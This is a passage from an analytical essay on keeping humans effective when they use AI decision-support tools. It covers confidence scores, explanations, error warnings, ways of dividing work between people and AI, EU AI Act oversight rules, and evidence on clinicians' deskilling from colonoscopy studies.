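| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The assistant in the last row was no better at the task than the people it advised, but they did significantly better with it than other participants did with the three more accurate assistants whose confidence was less informative.

Few real tools will sort as well as that one. Accuracy and sensitivity also tend to go together. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between them on a reading-comprehension test across 102 versions of older open language models, so a buyer will rarely face a stark choice between the two. The participants also saw the correct answer after every trial, which let them learn how reliable the confidence scores were. A doctor waits days for a laboratory result, and if she and the tool both miss a polyp, she gets no result because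 no tissue is sent.

The advantage also disappears when the user performs at chance level, because she should then always defer to the AI, and only its accuracy matters. In the clinic, confidence scores that separate the AI's correct answers from its errors would help an experienced doctor more than a trainee in her first week.

### Explanations

Many developers try to help users spot errors by explaining outputs. A feature-based explanation shows how much each input, such as an applicant's income, pushed the output up or down. A counterfactual explanation describes what change would have led to a different output, for example "if the applicant had 5,000 euros less debt, the system would have recommended the loan".

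Buijsman and colleagues are sceptical of current explanation techniques. In the studies they cite, explanations did not make people better at rejecting wrong outputs and accepting right ones, or at predicting what a system would do with a new input. They accept that better explanations might help, and would welcome ones that also reveal the values behind an output.

Newer experiments have had more mixed results. In a loan-approval task, Cau (2025) found that feature-based explanations did not make people more accurate, while counterfactual explanations did, even though people found them harder to understand. Asking users which explanations they like may therefore be a poor way to choose them.

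Matschak and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help and gave some of them feature-based explanations of individual outputs. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer negative consultations. But perceived transparency also increased people's trust in the AI's competence and made them see it as more responsible for the result, and both of these were associated with more negative consultations. There was no comparable effect on positive consultations. The experimenters controlled only the explanations, so the evidence about the effects of trust and perceived responsibility is weaker. Still, the results make it plausible that the research is so inconsistent because explanations give people material for checking an output but also look like a sign that someone has already checked it.

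Explanations can also teach people about their own abilities. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments, one with 149 German estate agents who predicted the listing prices of flats and one with 200 finance and insurance workers who predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. For each case, they could make the prediction or delegate it to an AI. Half of them first saw charts and examples showing how the AI generally used each piece of information. The people who saw these judged their own ability more accurately, and as a result delegated more often and more effectively.

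The improvement occurred mainly when the AI's logic differed from the participant's. For example, a loan officer may start to doubt her judgment of new clients when she learns that the AI gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new client, a factor she had mostly ignored. In the experiments, such doubts were largely justified because people had been overconfident. But if the AI's unusual logic were mistaken, the same explanation could lead a competent person to abandon a sound judgment, which is close to what metacognitive deskilling means.

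These participants did not see the AI's predictions until the experiment was over, so the result is about knowing when to delegate a task to the AI. A doctor who already sees the AI's prediction on the screen has to decide whether to accept it. The evidence that explanations help with that decision is still limited, and a clinic has little reason to pay extra for them unless the vendor can show that users who get explanations more often keep their own correct answers when the AI disagrees.

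### Confidence and uncertainty estimates

One simple proposal is to publish how well the tool performs. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that users need to know how reliable an AI is, but don't need to trust it morally, the way they trust a friend to do the right thing for the right reasons. A reliability score can give users this information. One such score is F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the tool flags. Dorsch and Deroy limit their claim to systems whose training data include the correct answers, so it applies to the polyp tool but not to a choice between longer life and greater comfort.

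A score is more useful than an appeal to trust, but an F1 score is the same for every box on the screen. It helps a doctor decide how far to rely on the tool in general, whereas the failure-signal argument is about which outputs to doubt. Breaking the score down by type of growth would help a little. If the clinic knew that the tool did badly on flat growths, a doctor could look harder wherever those tend to occur.

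An uncertainty estimate applies to a single output. Many image classifiers produce a probability along with each label. For language models, developers can use the probabilities of the words in an answer, or generate several answers to the same question and check whether they match. Users sometimes do a crude version of the second method by accident. Dorsch and Deroy mention child-welfare screeners in the United States who came to consider their tool unreliable because its risk score seemed to change when they ran it again with the same information.

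Confidence scores need to be accurate because they affect how people use the AI. Cau found that high stated confidence made people rely on the AI more and think less hard. That is reasonable if the AI is more likely to be right when its stated confidence is high. Otherwise, the score leads the doctor to check less when she most needs to, and she might have been safer without it. A vendor who advertises confidence scores should be able to state how well the scores separate right outputs from wrong ones in patients like the clinic's own.

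### Outlier warnings and defeaters

A system can also warn users without estimating its own confidence. Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving users defeaters, meaning information that gives them reason to doubt or reject an output. They distinguish two kinds, which are easier to call reliability warnings and contrary evidence. A reliability warning gives users reason to doubt that the AI is reliable in the case at hand, while contrary evidence supports a different conclusion. Buijsman and colleagues call these undermining and undercutting defeaters, but most philosophers of knowledge would call them undercutting and rebutting defeaters.

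An outlier warning alerts users that the AI may be less reliable because an input is very different from its training data. Software can already check each new input for this. During a colonoscopy, for example, a polyp-detection tool might show a warning if the patient's bowel had an unusual shape after surgery, or if the camera was a model that the developers had never used. The doctor would then know to rely less on the tool, though the warning wouldn't indicate whether there was a polyp.

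Outlier warnings catch only one source of error. A tool that has learned an accidental pattern, like the one that confuses yellow objects with bananas, can fail on ordinary inputs. A polyp detector with this flaw could miss a flat polyp in clear, typical footage, and no outlier warning would appear. It is also unclear what would count as an outlier for a chat assistant trained on very varied text.

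Contrary evidence often comes from facts that the AI does not consider. NarxCare, the opioid-risk system, screens a patient's whole history of medicine purchases, which can include painkillers bought for a pet. A woman whose old dog needed strong painkillers could therefore look as if she were collecting opioids for herself. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a supporting system could highlight prescriptions from vets, or that doctors could consider patients' explanations and ask for proof where necessary.

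The example doesn't fit their definition neatly. The dog's prescription removes one reason to suspect the woman of addiction, but it isn't evidence that she is free of it. That makes it a good example of undercutting in the usual sense. A doctor who learns about the dog should disregard that part of the score and still assess the patient for addiction.

In child-welfare screening, people supply the contrary evidence themselves. The screeners whom Dorsch and Deroy discuss receive a risk score for each call about possible mistreatment, but they also consider things the tool has no access to, such as a caller's motives, since parents in custody battles sometimes report each other repeatedly. Dorsch and Deroy write that studies of this tool have consistently found no problem of over-reliance. It may help that the screeners know specific things the score leaves out.

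That suggests any buyer could inexpensively help users by asking the developer for a list of relevant facts that the system ignores and putting it where users will see it. The list will contain only the gaps that somebody has noticed. It also won't help much where institutions punish people for disagreeing with the system, as happens to doctors who exceed NarxCare's advice. Warnings that advice is slanted towards certain values are harder to build, since there is often no agreed neutral version of the advice for comparison. They belong with the design of advice about values.

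### How many warnings people can use

Any warning system will sometimes be wrong too, and most of its warnings can be false even if it catches most of the AI's errors. Suppose the polyp tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and the clinic adds a warning that catches 80 percent of them but also appears in 10 percent of the cases where the tool was right. Clinicians would then see 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones.

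The warning then marks 40 of the 50 errors and misses the other ten. It also marks 95 of the 950 correct outputs, so about 30 percent of the 135 warnings the doctor sees are right.

| AI errors in 1,000 cases | Correct outputs flagged by mistake | Total warnings | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 135 | 40 (30%) |
| 50 | 4% | 78 | 40 (51%) |
| 10 | 10% | 107 | 8 (7%) |

In the last row, the tool is five times better and the warning stays the same. Nearly all the alarms are now false because so few errors are left to find. A warning that works well with one version of a tool may be useless with the next, so the clinic would need to test the tool and warning together again after each update.

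A warning that is right 30 percent of the time can still be useful. If the doctor picked cases to recheck at random, only 5 percent would contain an error, so the warning helps her find six times as many errors per case rechecked. The cases without a warning are also safer than average, with 10 errors in 865. The 135 warnings are well worth checking if each takes a few more seconds of holding the camera still, but the staff won't have time if each takes an hour with a patient's file.

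A doctor who finds that seven out of ten warnings are false may start to dismiss them quickly, which is known as alert fatigue. If she ignores half of them, whether or not they are right, she will miss about 20 of the marked errors as well as the 10 unmarked ones, so about 30 of the original 50 will get through. Even a warning she takes seriously helps only if she can recognise the mistake when she looks again.

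### Who should have to notice

In a 2025 reply to the framework, *Meta-cognitive competence and AI-assisted decision-making*, Sass argued for putting more weight on explanations and uncertainty estimates, together with professional training in how to use them. As Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) summarise the proposal in *The Role of Digital Literacy in Maintaining Autonomy in AI Decision-Support*, users would learn to recognise different types of uncertainty so that they know when to reflect on an output and when they can accept it. Sass also wants these methods tested in each field where people will use them.

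The numbers above show why doctors need training. Without it, they may give up on a useful warning because they don't know that a 30 percent hit rate is respectable, or buy an uninformative confidence display because they confuse calibration with sensitivity.

Buijsman and colleagues agree that uncertainty estimates are part of the answer, but object that Sass's proposal places too much of the burden on users and too little on designers. They question whether accurate estimates and rare alerts would be enough. Drivers who supervise a mostly reliable car stop paying attention and react more slowly, however well they understand that it can fail. A clinician with little to do except wait for an uncertain case may lose attention in the same way. Some workplaces also reward quick decisions and penalise people who take the time to question an output, which better AI literacy will not change.

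They admit that it's an open question whether uncertainty warnings will fail the way monitoring in cars does. There are a few hints that the answer depends on what users do. In the dots experiment, people improved greatly with informative confidence scores, but they had to answer every question themselves first and were shown the result each time. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar with a misleading AI assistant. People trusted it less when the interface gave them ways to verify its claims, whether using them was required or optional. The experiment measured trust and credibility, though, and lower trust is an improvement only when the assistant deserves less trust.

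Alternatively, Buijsman and colleagues suggest using uncertainty as a filter. The AI would decide low-uncertainty cases automatically, and people would see only the rest. With the figures above, a doctor would examine 135 cases carefully, and the AI would decide the other 865. This changes the AI's role, and other divisions of labour might make many warnings unnecessary. But the filter depends on the same well-sorted estimates as Sass's proposal, and no doctor would have a chance to catch the 10 errors among the 865 before they reached patients.

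## Dividing the work between the person and the AI

Filtering cases by uncertainty is one of several ways to divide a decision between a person and an AI. Buijsman and colleagues contrast two broad arrangements. In a joint task, the person and the AI work on the same decision, often with the person correcting the AI. In an independent task, the person does the whole task without seeing the AI's output, and someone combines the results afterwards.

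They prefer independent tasks because checking a tool's work weakens a person's attention and skill. If a doctor reviews 20 cases a day from a tool that errs once in 200 cases, she sees an error about once every two working weeks. Her attention drifts between errors, so she may miss one. She also rarely does the task herself, so she gets worse at it and depends on the tool more.

Most real arrangements fit one of five roles. The table gives their likely effects, some of which rest on better evidence than others.

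| Role | Accuracy | Attention | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides, person checks | Often little better than the AI alone | Weakest when errors are rare | Very little |
| AI drafts, person edits | Better where the AI is good at the task, worse where it is convincingly wrong | Goes to the draft more than to the problem | Editing only |
| Person decides, then sees the AI's advice | Can beat both, but people often keep wrong answers | Full for the first judgment | The whole task |
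| AI settles easy cases, person gets the rest | Depends on how well the AI sorts cases | High, since each case needs thought | Hard cases only |
| Person and AI judge separately | More found, but more false alarms | Full | The whole task |

### Checking and drafting

Supervising an automated car is the standard example of a checking job. Buijsman and colleagues claim that drivers react more slowly the more they trust the car, citing a simulator experiment by Payre, Cestac and Delhomme (2016), *Fully Automated Driving*. In the experiment, 69 drivers practised with a fully automated car, about half of them in a simple session and the rest in a more elaborate one. When an emergency forced the drivers to take over, those with more trust reacted more slowly only if they had done the simple practice. So some of the problem may be poor preparation, which better training could fix without changing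 the driver's role.

An experiment with recruiters suggests that a good tool can make people careless. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes how Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters whose AI was 85 percent accurate did worse, spent less time on the task and clicked on less of the material than those whose AI was 75 percent accurate.

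Buijsman and colleagues write that the quality of consultants' problem-solving dropped by 23 percent when a language model wrote the first draft. They rely on an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, reported in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), but the 23 percent figure there describes a narrower finding.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of an experiment with 758 consultants, 373 of whom had to decide which of a fictitious company's three brands deserved investment. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes containing details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the problem so that GPT-4, the leading model at the time, would get it wrong on the first attempt.

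| Group | Chose the right brand | Average time | Coherence of the argument (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with training | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Taken together, the consultants with GPT-4 were right about 65 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent for the group without it. That difference of 19 percentage points is a relative fall of about 23 percent. The 23 percent therefore measures right answers to a single question, chosen so that the model would get it wrong, and not the general quality of reports. The consultants could also use GPT-4 however they liked, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of starting from a draft.

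The study still gives a buyer reason to worry about AI-assisted drafts. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI-assisted arguments more coherent, even those that recommended the wrong brand. The trained consultants did worst, although their training had warned them not to rely heavily on GPT-4 for this kind of problem. Candelon and colleagues suspect that the training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4.

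The other consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, a task GPT-4 was good at. Those who used GPT-4 scored about 30 percent higher than those who didn't, and their final text tended to rank lower the further it departed from GPT-4's draft. But their ideas were 41 percent less varied as a group, and editing did little to restore the variety. Current models would probably solve the brand problem, so the experiment is little help in estimating how often drafts are wrong today. It's more useful as evidence of how people treat a fluent draft that is wrong.

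### Advice after the person's own judgment

A designer can instead show the AI's answer only after the person has given their own. This keeps the person in practice, but it saves no time, and people become attached to their first answer. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw advice from an AI that was 86 percent accurate. When the AI disagreed, they kept their first answer 72 percent of the time. Without advice, people got only slightly more than half of the reviews right, so most of the answers they kept must have been wrong.

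Those participants were amateurs at a task few people do well. An experienced doctor has better reason to stick to her own judgment, so the arrangement suits her much better than it would suit a trainee. The arrangement also produces the data an assessor needs to measure appropriate reliance.

### Passing on only the hard cases

Buijsman describes a health insurer whose AI scores each claim. The insurer automatically pays claims with a high enough score and checks a sample of them. Employees are told that the remaining claims are complicated cases that need human attention, and they assess them without AI help. Many of these claims turn out to be valid. The AI never rejects a claim by itself, and there is always an employee who can explain a rejection.

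Much of the appeal comes from the insurer automating approvals, where a mistake loses the company some money. If the bowel clinic let its tool declare stretches of bowel clear, the errors would be missed polyps, and patients would bear the consequences. The clinic would therefore need a far stricter threshold and would automate less.

The effect on skill is uncertain. The employee gets a steady supply of demanding work, which should help her stay attentive. But she no longer sees ordinary claims, so she may lose her sense of what a normal one looks like. A trainee would miss the easy cases that beginners usually learn from.

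### Judging separately

Breast screening shows how separate judgments combine. Suppose 100 of the women screened have cancer. A radiologist finds 75 of the cancers and an AI finds 80. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss a given cancer is 0.25 × 0.20, or 5 percent. A clinic that follows up every case either one flags will therefore find 95 of the 100 cancers.

False alarms add up too. Suppose the radiologist wrongly flags 4 percent of the 19,900 healthy women and the AI wrongly flags 5 percent, again independently.

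| Rule for following up | Cancers found (of 100) | Healthy women flagged (of 19,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist flags | 75 | 796 |
| AI flags | 80 | 995 |
| Either flags, misses unrelated | 95 | 1,751 |
| Either flags, 15 misses shared | 85 | 1,751 |
| Both flag, unrelated | 60 | 40 |

The row with shared misses is probably closer to real life, because some tumours are faint or hidden behind dense tissue and are hard for everyone to see. If the radiologist and the AI both miss the same 15 cancers, adding the radiologist catches only 5 more cancers than the AI finds alone and produces 756 more false alarms. If she misses all 20 of the cancers the AI misses, she adds none. A buyer therefore needs to know how far the misses overlap, which can't be worked out from two separate accuracy figures.

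Dembrower and colleagues (2023) tested separate reading in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Two radiologists and an AI all read the images of 55,581 women screened in 2021 and 2022, so the researchers could compare different pairs of readers. One radiologist plus the AI flagged 261 cancers, while the two radiologists flagged 250. The AI alone flagged 246, so a radiologist added 15, or about 6 percent. In the worked example, where the misses are unrelated, the radiologist adds 19 percent. A likely reason for the difference is that the radiologist and the AI tended to miss the same cancers. Radiologists discussed the flagged images before deciding which women to call back, which kept false alarms down.

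A newer and larger Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to a joint arrangement between radiologists and AI. In the joint arrangement, the AI scored each mammogram, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. On accuracy alone, there is no clear reason to hide the AI's output from radiologists. The case for hiding it depends on how years of seeing the marks would affect their skill, which neither trial was designed to measure.

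Separate reading also reduces the radiologist's autonomy in a way that Buijsman and colleagues don't discuss. Under the rule that either flag is enough, she still forms her own judgment and stays in practice, but she can't dismiss the AI's flag, so she loses some control over the outcome. This may not trouble her much, since she had no veto over a human colleague's flag either, and a discussion stage gives her back some of that control.

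### Keeping the person in charge of the reasons

Buijsman and colleagues' other favourable example is a car that guides the driver through touch. The accelerator changes its resistance and the steering wheel nudges the driver's hands, but the driver still steers. They write that this kind of support does not slow reactions, but the reference they give is a misprint that leads to a book on the foundations of ethics, so the claim rests on their paper alone.

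*Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011), a review of similar systems, supports the same conclusion. In one simulator study, drivers who had to swerve around an obstacle responded at least 100 milliseconds faster with guidance than without it, and crashed less. In another experiment, guidance that kept pulling drivers towards the centre of the lane led to more collisions with objects placed there. Most studies compared guidance with ordinary driving, not full automation, and the review found no proof that guidance preserves skill.

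This example doesn't fit the contrast between joint and independent tasks very well, because the driver and the machine turn the same wheel at the same time. But as with separate reading, the person does the whole task. That may matter more than working independently, and it would allow designs in which the person sees the AI's output but can't finish the job by accepting it.

Buijsman's 2026 paper reaches a similar position from a debate about whether AI systems must be explainable. Some philosophers say that accuracy is enough. His argument against reducing people to checkers runs roughly as follows:

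1. In high-stakes settings an AI's output usually passes through a person, who may follow it too much or too little. A more accurate AI therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions.
2. People affected by a decision need reasons for it so that they can challenge it, and institutions need reasons so that they can correct mistakes.
3. Someone who mainly approves the output of an opaque system often can't give those reasons.
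4. So designers should avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, and look for roles in which a person decides on grounds they can state.

One of his examples is a sepsis tool that suggests hypotheses and the tests that would most reduce the doctor's uncertainty. The doctor, not the tool, then makes the diagnosis from test results she understands. This divides the work by stage, so it can suit decisions that two readers couldn't sensibly make in parallel.

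Step 3 is weaker than it looks, because a careful checker can re-examine the case and form her own reasons. The recruiter experiment suggests that many won't, but people might behave differently under other conditions. The sepsis tool also influences decisions, because the choice of tests determines which evidence the doctor sees. Buijsman addresses this by assuming that clinicians stay skilled at choosing tests, but the tool itself might erode that skill. He also concedes that his argument from outcomes doesn't count against an opaque system that leads to better results despite these problems. He would then have to rely on what people are owed apart from outcomes, such as a say in decisions about their lives.

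### When separation costs too much

Some tasks are hard to split. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of programming, where an assistant is useful mainly because it works on the same code as the person. They recommend regular practice without the AI in such cases. Colonoscopy is hard to split because the doctor can reach a polyp only while the camera is beside it, whereas a mammogram stays on file. The clinic's tool would have to withhold its boxes until the doctor had finished a stretch of bowel, and going back to anything she had missed would make the examination longer.

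Time is a more general obstacle. Separate reading saved work in Sweden because the AI could replace a second radiologist. Where only one person did the job before, as in the bowel clinic, it saves no work because that person still does all of it. The clinic would be paying for the AI only to find more polyps. That may be worth it when cancer is at stake, but few firms would pay for an AI that drafts letters if employees had to write their own before reading its drafts.

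It's also possible that people should interfere less. In the recruiter experiment, more experienced recruiters did better with the weaker AI but worse with the more accurate ones, apparently because they were more willing to override the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the person.

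These results count against giving a person the final say merely because a human ought to have it. They also don't favour having a person check the AI's answers, the role in which people most directly overrule a better system. When a question has a right answer and the AI is clearly more accurate, the serious alternatives are to automate the decision or to use separate readings and combine them by a tested rule. Keeping the person as a checker could reduce both accuracy and skill. The results don't carry over to choices like the 81-year-old man's, which have no answer key to show that the AI is better.

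### Penalties for disagreeing

People's official role can differ from their role in practice. Doctors who use NarxCare are allowed to prescribe more opioids than it advises, but they risk their licences by doing so. Buijsman and colleagues blame the standing that institutions give such a system. If everyone assumes that it is more objective than doctors, a doctor who goes against its advice looks suspicious.

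Suppose a doctor is 80 percent sure that a score is wrong. If she overrules it and is mistaken, she faces an investigation. If she follows it and the patient suffers, she can say that she followed the system. She therefore has good personal grounds to follow the score even when she has good medical grounds to overrule it.

Milder pressures, such as the rewards for speed that Buijsman and colleagues mention, work the same way. Even a well-meant review can have this effect. Suppose a clinic's doctors follow a tool in 950 cases, 30 of them wrongly, and overrule it in 50 cases, 5 of them wrongly. If managers review only the overrides, they will find the 5 mistakes doctors made by overruling the tool and miss the 30 they made by following it. Reviewing a random sample of both kinds of case would be fairer and would show whether overrides help.

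Radiologists can still be pressured to agree with the AI when they read scans separately from it. A hospital could count how often each radiologist's flags differ from the AI's and ask the outliers to explain why. Radiologists would soon learn to flag what they expected the AI to flag, and the two readings would no longer be independent.

### What EU law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training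 and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

Most of Article 14 describes a person who monitors a system and steps in, the role that Buijsman and colleagues trust least. The article mostly leaves the division of work open, but for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, it requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions in areas such as policing. Labelling an output as decision support and leaving the final decision to a person, which Buijsman describes as the most visible way to provide oversight,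 can leave that person with very little to do.

The article's stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so under the law, keeping the overseer skilled is only a means to that end. The Act also doesn't specify how an employer must treat an overseer who overrules the system. A doctor facing discipline for an override could argue that she never had the authority Article 26 requires, but a hospital that wants its doctors to be free to disagree with the system would do better to protect that freedom in its own rules.

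## Keeping trained people's skills from fading

A doctor who is free to overrule the polyp tool still needs the skill to find polyps without it and confidence in her own findings. Buijsman and colleagues call losing that skill cognitive deskilling and losing that confidence metacognitive deskilling.

### Two ways of coming to depend on a tool

Cognitive deskilling starts when the tool takes over some of the doctor's searching. With less practice, she gets worse at spotting flat or half-hidden growths and finds fewer polyps without the tool. Leaving it on then becomes the sensible choice for her patients, so she practises even less.

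Metacognitive deskilling can start while a doctor's skill is intact. She watches an AI tool find polyps all day and begins to doubt her own judgment. She accepts the tool's boxes even when she would once have dismissed them, and she avoids working without it. After enough time without practice, her skill fades too, and her doubts become accurate. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Eric Poon, a senior official at the US hospital system Duke Health, describes something like the early stage: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

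Losing confidence isn't always bad. A doctor who used to overrate herself, and learns from the tool that she misses flat polyps, now judges her ability more accurately. The loss of confidence counts as deskilling only if it leaves her less confident than her ability warrants. It may be more dangerous if her skill fades and her confidence doesn't, because she would see no reason to practise.

The remedies differ as well. Practice can restore a faded skill, but a doctor who has only lost confidence needs to see evidence that she is still good at the job.

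### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling among experts comes from clinics much like the invented one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer.

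The centres installed a polyp-detection tool in late 2021, which then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, to let the doctors get used to the tool. They compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before installation with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after.

| Centre | Detection rate before (examinations) | Detection rate after (examinations) |
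|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (197) | 21.0% (157) |
| 2 | 21.7% (198) | 20.9% (110) |
| 3 | 39.7% (199) | 27.6% (192) |
| 4 | 22.9% (201) | 19.0% (189) |
| All | 28.4% (795) | 22.4% (648) |

The overall fall was 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which is consistent with anything from a slight decline to the loss of more than a third of the original rate. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms.

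The fall was very uneven, though. It was largest at the two centres that had the highest rates beforehand. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop at the best centres could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

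### What else could explain the fall

Because the study compares two periods, anything else that changed between autumn and winter might have caused the difference. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study includes almost twice as many examinations from the second period as from the first. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but a larger share of them were men, who are more likely to have adenomas.

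The researchers also had no data on withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends searching while drawing the camera back out. Doctors who hurry find less. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, calls the missing data important and adds that detection was low throughout, at 25.7 percent across both periods, compared with a US target of 35 percent.

Margondai and colleagues report another objection from the published criticism, which is that the number of adenomas per examination and the number of advanced adenomas did not fall significantly. This is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The first half of the objection is weak, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about a fifth, the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas did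 stay level, but these tend to be larger, so a less attentive doctor might still see them.

With the tool switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the tool arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. This result is harder to explain, because if the tool worked as well as it has in many trials, it should have made up for much of any lost skill. Either the tool added little at these centres, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. If they did, part of the six-point fall was not caused by lost skill.

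Three months is also a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill, especially since they did almost half of their examinations in that time without the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when the tool was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when a polyp-detection tool was running. A doctor used to waiting for the tool's boxes may keep waiting for them when it is off. That would be more a bad habit than a faded skill. It might disappear quickly once the doctor noticed it, but extra unaided practice might not prevent it, since these doctors already had plenty.

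### The letters and the reply

Stefan Buijsman, one of the philosophers behind the autonomy framework, co-signed *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the study. The signatories describe the change as skill reallocation. When a tool reliably watches for polyps, doctors may practise that part less and pay more attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but the Polish figures show no offsetting gain, since no measure of unaided detection improved significantly.

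In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors will look for the tool's marks and stop looking for polyps. They point to sessile serrated lesions, growths that the Polish study did not count in its detection rate. The Polish researchers replied that they agreed the loss might be larger for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

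### Studies that found no loss

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at a Japanese centre that had installed a polyp-detection tool in half of its examination rooms. The study compared 2,356 examinations with the tool to 2,356 without it, matched so that the patients were similar. Doctors' unaided detection did not decline. It improved among those who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent and stayed about the same among the others.

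An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that it came from a single centre and that the team included developers of the tool. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raised the more troubling point that doctors had found 31 invasive cancers in the examinations without the tool and only 16 in those with it. They suggest that the boxes may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so the patients in the two groups probably differed in some way the matching had missed. That explanation seems more likely, but the exchange shows why a clinic should record what kinds of growth its doctors find as well as how often they find one.

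A prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, covered 5,013 colonoscopies by six experienced and seven inexperienced doctors. Their unaided detection did not change significantly after they had used the AI tool. With only 13 doctors, the trial can't rule out a small loss of skill.

These results make a rapid, general loss of skill seem less likely. They are less reassuring about clinics that never switch the tool off, because the Japanese doctors worked in rooms with and without it throughout and so got the regular unaided practice that Buijsman and colleagues recommend. Many doctors don't get that practice. In a survey of 124 doctors who treat US veterans, described in the American Gastroenterological Association's news report *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, about three-quarters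 said they used such a tool in more than 80 percent of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies.

There is little evidence from the rest of medicine. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched for studies of AI and diagnosis up to August 2026. Of the review's nine main studies, only the Polish one measured what doctors could do without AI after using it. Sánchez concludes that such studies do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

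### Evidence from other jobs

Other professions have used software for part of their work for longer. Buijsman and colleagues cite research finding that, among auditors with similar amounts of experience, those who had worked mainly with audit-support systems were less able to do audit tasks. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and, when their employer took it away, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Neither case involved random assignment, and the accountants' system was not AI. Still, they suggest that ten years of disuse can erode skills even if three months may not.

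Self-reports are weaker evidence. Financial professionals told the researcher Wessel that as they relied more on decision support, they knew less about their customers and how to do tasks without it. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, office workers and other professionals who had more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. Like Gerlich's study, the survey found only a correlation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, a survey about AI for doctors who advise ambulance crews remotely, one respondent feared that a doctor might eventually stop trusting their own abilities and experience.

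People may accurately report that they think less about a task and still be able to do it if they tried. They may also fail to notice that a skill has faded. Reports of lost confidence are more informative, since confidence is partly a feeling. But they don't show whether the lower confidence is mistaken, and it counts as metacognitive deskilling only if it is.

### A routine for staying in practice

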